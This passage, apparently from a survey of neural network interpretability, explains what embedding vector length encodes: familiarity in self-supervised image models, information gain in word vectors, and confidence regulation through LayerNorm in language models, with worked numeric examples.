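The scale code suits sequences that a network reads back in order, but it would be a poor way to store facts that must be retrieved in any order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, which they did not test. Such a code is less necessary for this task in a transformer, which keeps a separate hidden state for each token and can attend to it later.

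### Length as confidence or informativeness

Besides the weak correlation with grammatical nesting that Vardhan and Teja reported, researchers have linked the length of a whole vector to how familiar an input is and how much a word reveals about its context. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied image models that learn without labels. Training makes the vectors for two altered copies of the same photograph point in similar directions. The training loss depends only on the angles between vectors, not their lengths.

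Length still varied with familiarity. In models trained on CIFAR-10, the vectors were longest for the training photographs, slightly shorter for new photographs of the same classes, and much shorter for CIFAR-100 photographs. A nearest-neighbour classifier that compared only directions was more accurate on images with longer vectors, and people agreed more about how to label those images.

Draganov and colleagues attribute this to how training changes a vector. Each update pushes the vector at right angles to itself, because moving it along its own direction would not change any angle. This makes the vector longer. For example, a vector of length 3 that moves by 1 at right angles ends up with length √10, or about 3.16. Common kinds of image receive more of these updates, and in a simulation with four classes of different sizes, the most common class ended up with the longest vectors. Real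 networks follow this rule only loosely, because all images share the same weights and an update for one image can shorten the vector of another.

In word vectors, length has almost the opposite meaning. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, examined vectors trained to predict which words appear near each other. They measured how much a word w reveals about its neighbours w′ by comparing the neighbours' probabilities near w with their overall frequencies:

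KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)]

Suppose a word can have only two possible neighbours, each making up half of all text. The word's information gain is 0 if it leaves them equally likely and 0.37, using natural logarithms, if it makes one of them 90% likely. In a corpus of 17 million words, "the" had a gain of 0.04, while "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, had 10.31.

For words that occurred more than 1,000 times, a straight line relating information gain to squared vector length explained 83% of the variation. The two are related because a word's vector determines its predicted neighbours. An average vector predicts roughly the overall word frequencies, and the predictions depart further from those frequencies as the vector moves away from the average. Rare words complicate the measurement because a word seen ten times appears to have very particular neighbours by chance. Oyama and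 colleagues corrected for this and still found that length helped to identify keywords and proper nouns.

A long vector therefore tends to indicate a familiar image but an unusual word. The vectors that language models use to score possible next tokens follow the same pattern as word vectors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that these vectors tend to be longer for tokens with a low probability of being generated.

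However, information about a token's frequency can be present without depending on vector length. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) notes that LayerNorm gives all token vectors nearly the same length before attention. Even so, in one attention head, the part of the score that depends only on the attended token had a rank correlation of −0.68 with that token's frequency.

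A language model also normalises its last hidden state, so the state's length can affect confidence in the next token only indirectly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes units in GPT-2 that add long vectors to the hidden state in directions that hardly affect any token's score. The final LayerNorm then divides the whole state by a larger number, which shrinks the differences between the scores and makes the model less confident.

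Suppose the top two tokens' scores differ by 2, which gives the first a probability of 88% if no other token is likely. If such a unit adds a vector as long as the hidden state and at right angles to it, the state becomes √2 times longer. After normalisation, the scores differ by only 1.41. The first token is still ahead, but its probability falls to 80%, so in this case greater length goes with lower confidence.

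The added vector also changes the hidden state's direction, and only this change in direction affects the output. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found the same units in models fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, where this mechanism cannot operate.

Whether length counts as semantic content depends partly on what it measures. Here it measures how familiar an image is from the training data, rather than what the image shows. Photographs of a cat and a lorry can have equally long vectors. Length also fails the stricter test of whether the network uses the information, because neither the training loss nor the nearest-neighbour classifier depends on it.

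Informativeness is more closely related to meaning, because how specific a word is forms part of what it means. Oyama and colleagues found that the length of a word's vector helps to distinguish a specific term from its broader category, such as "munchkin" from "cat". But words with unrelated meanings can be equally specific, so length alone cannot identify a word.
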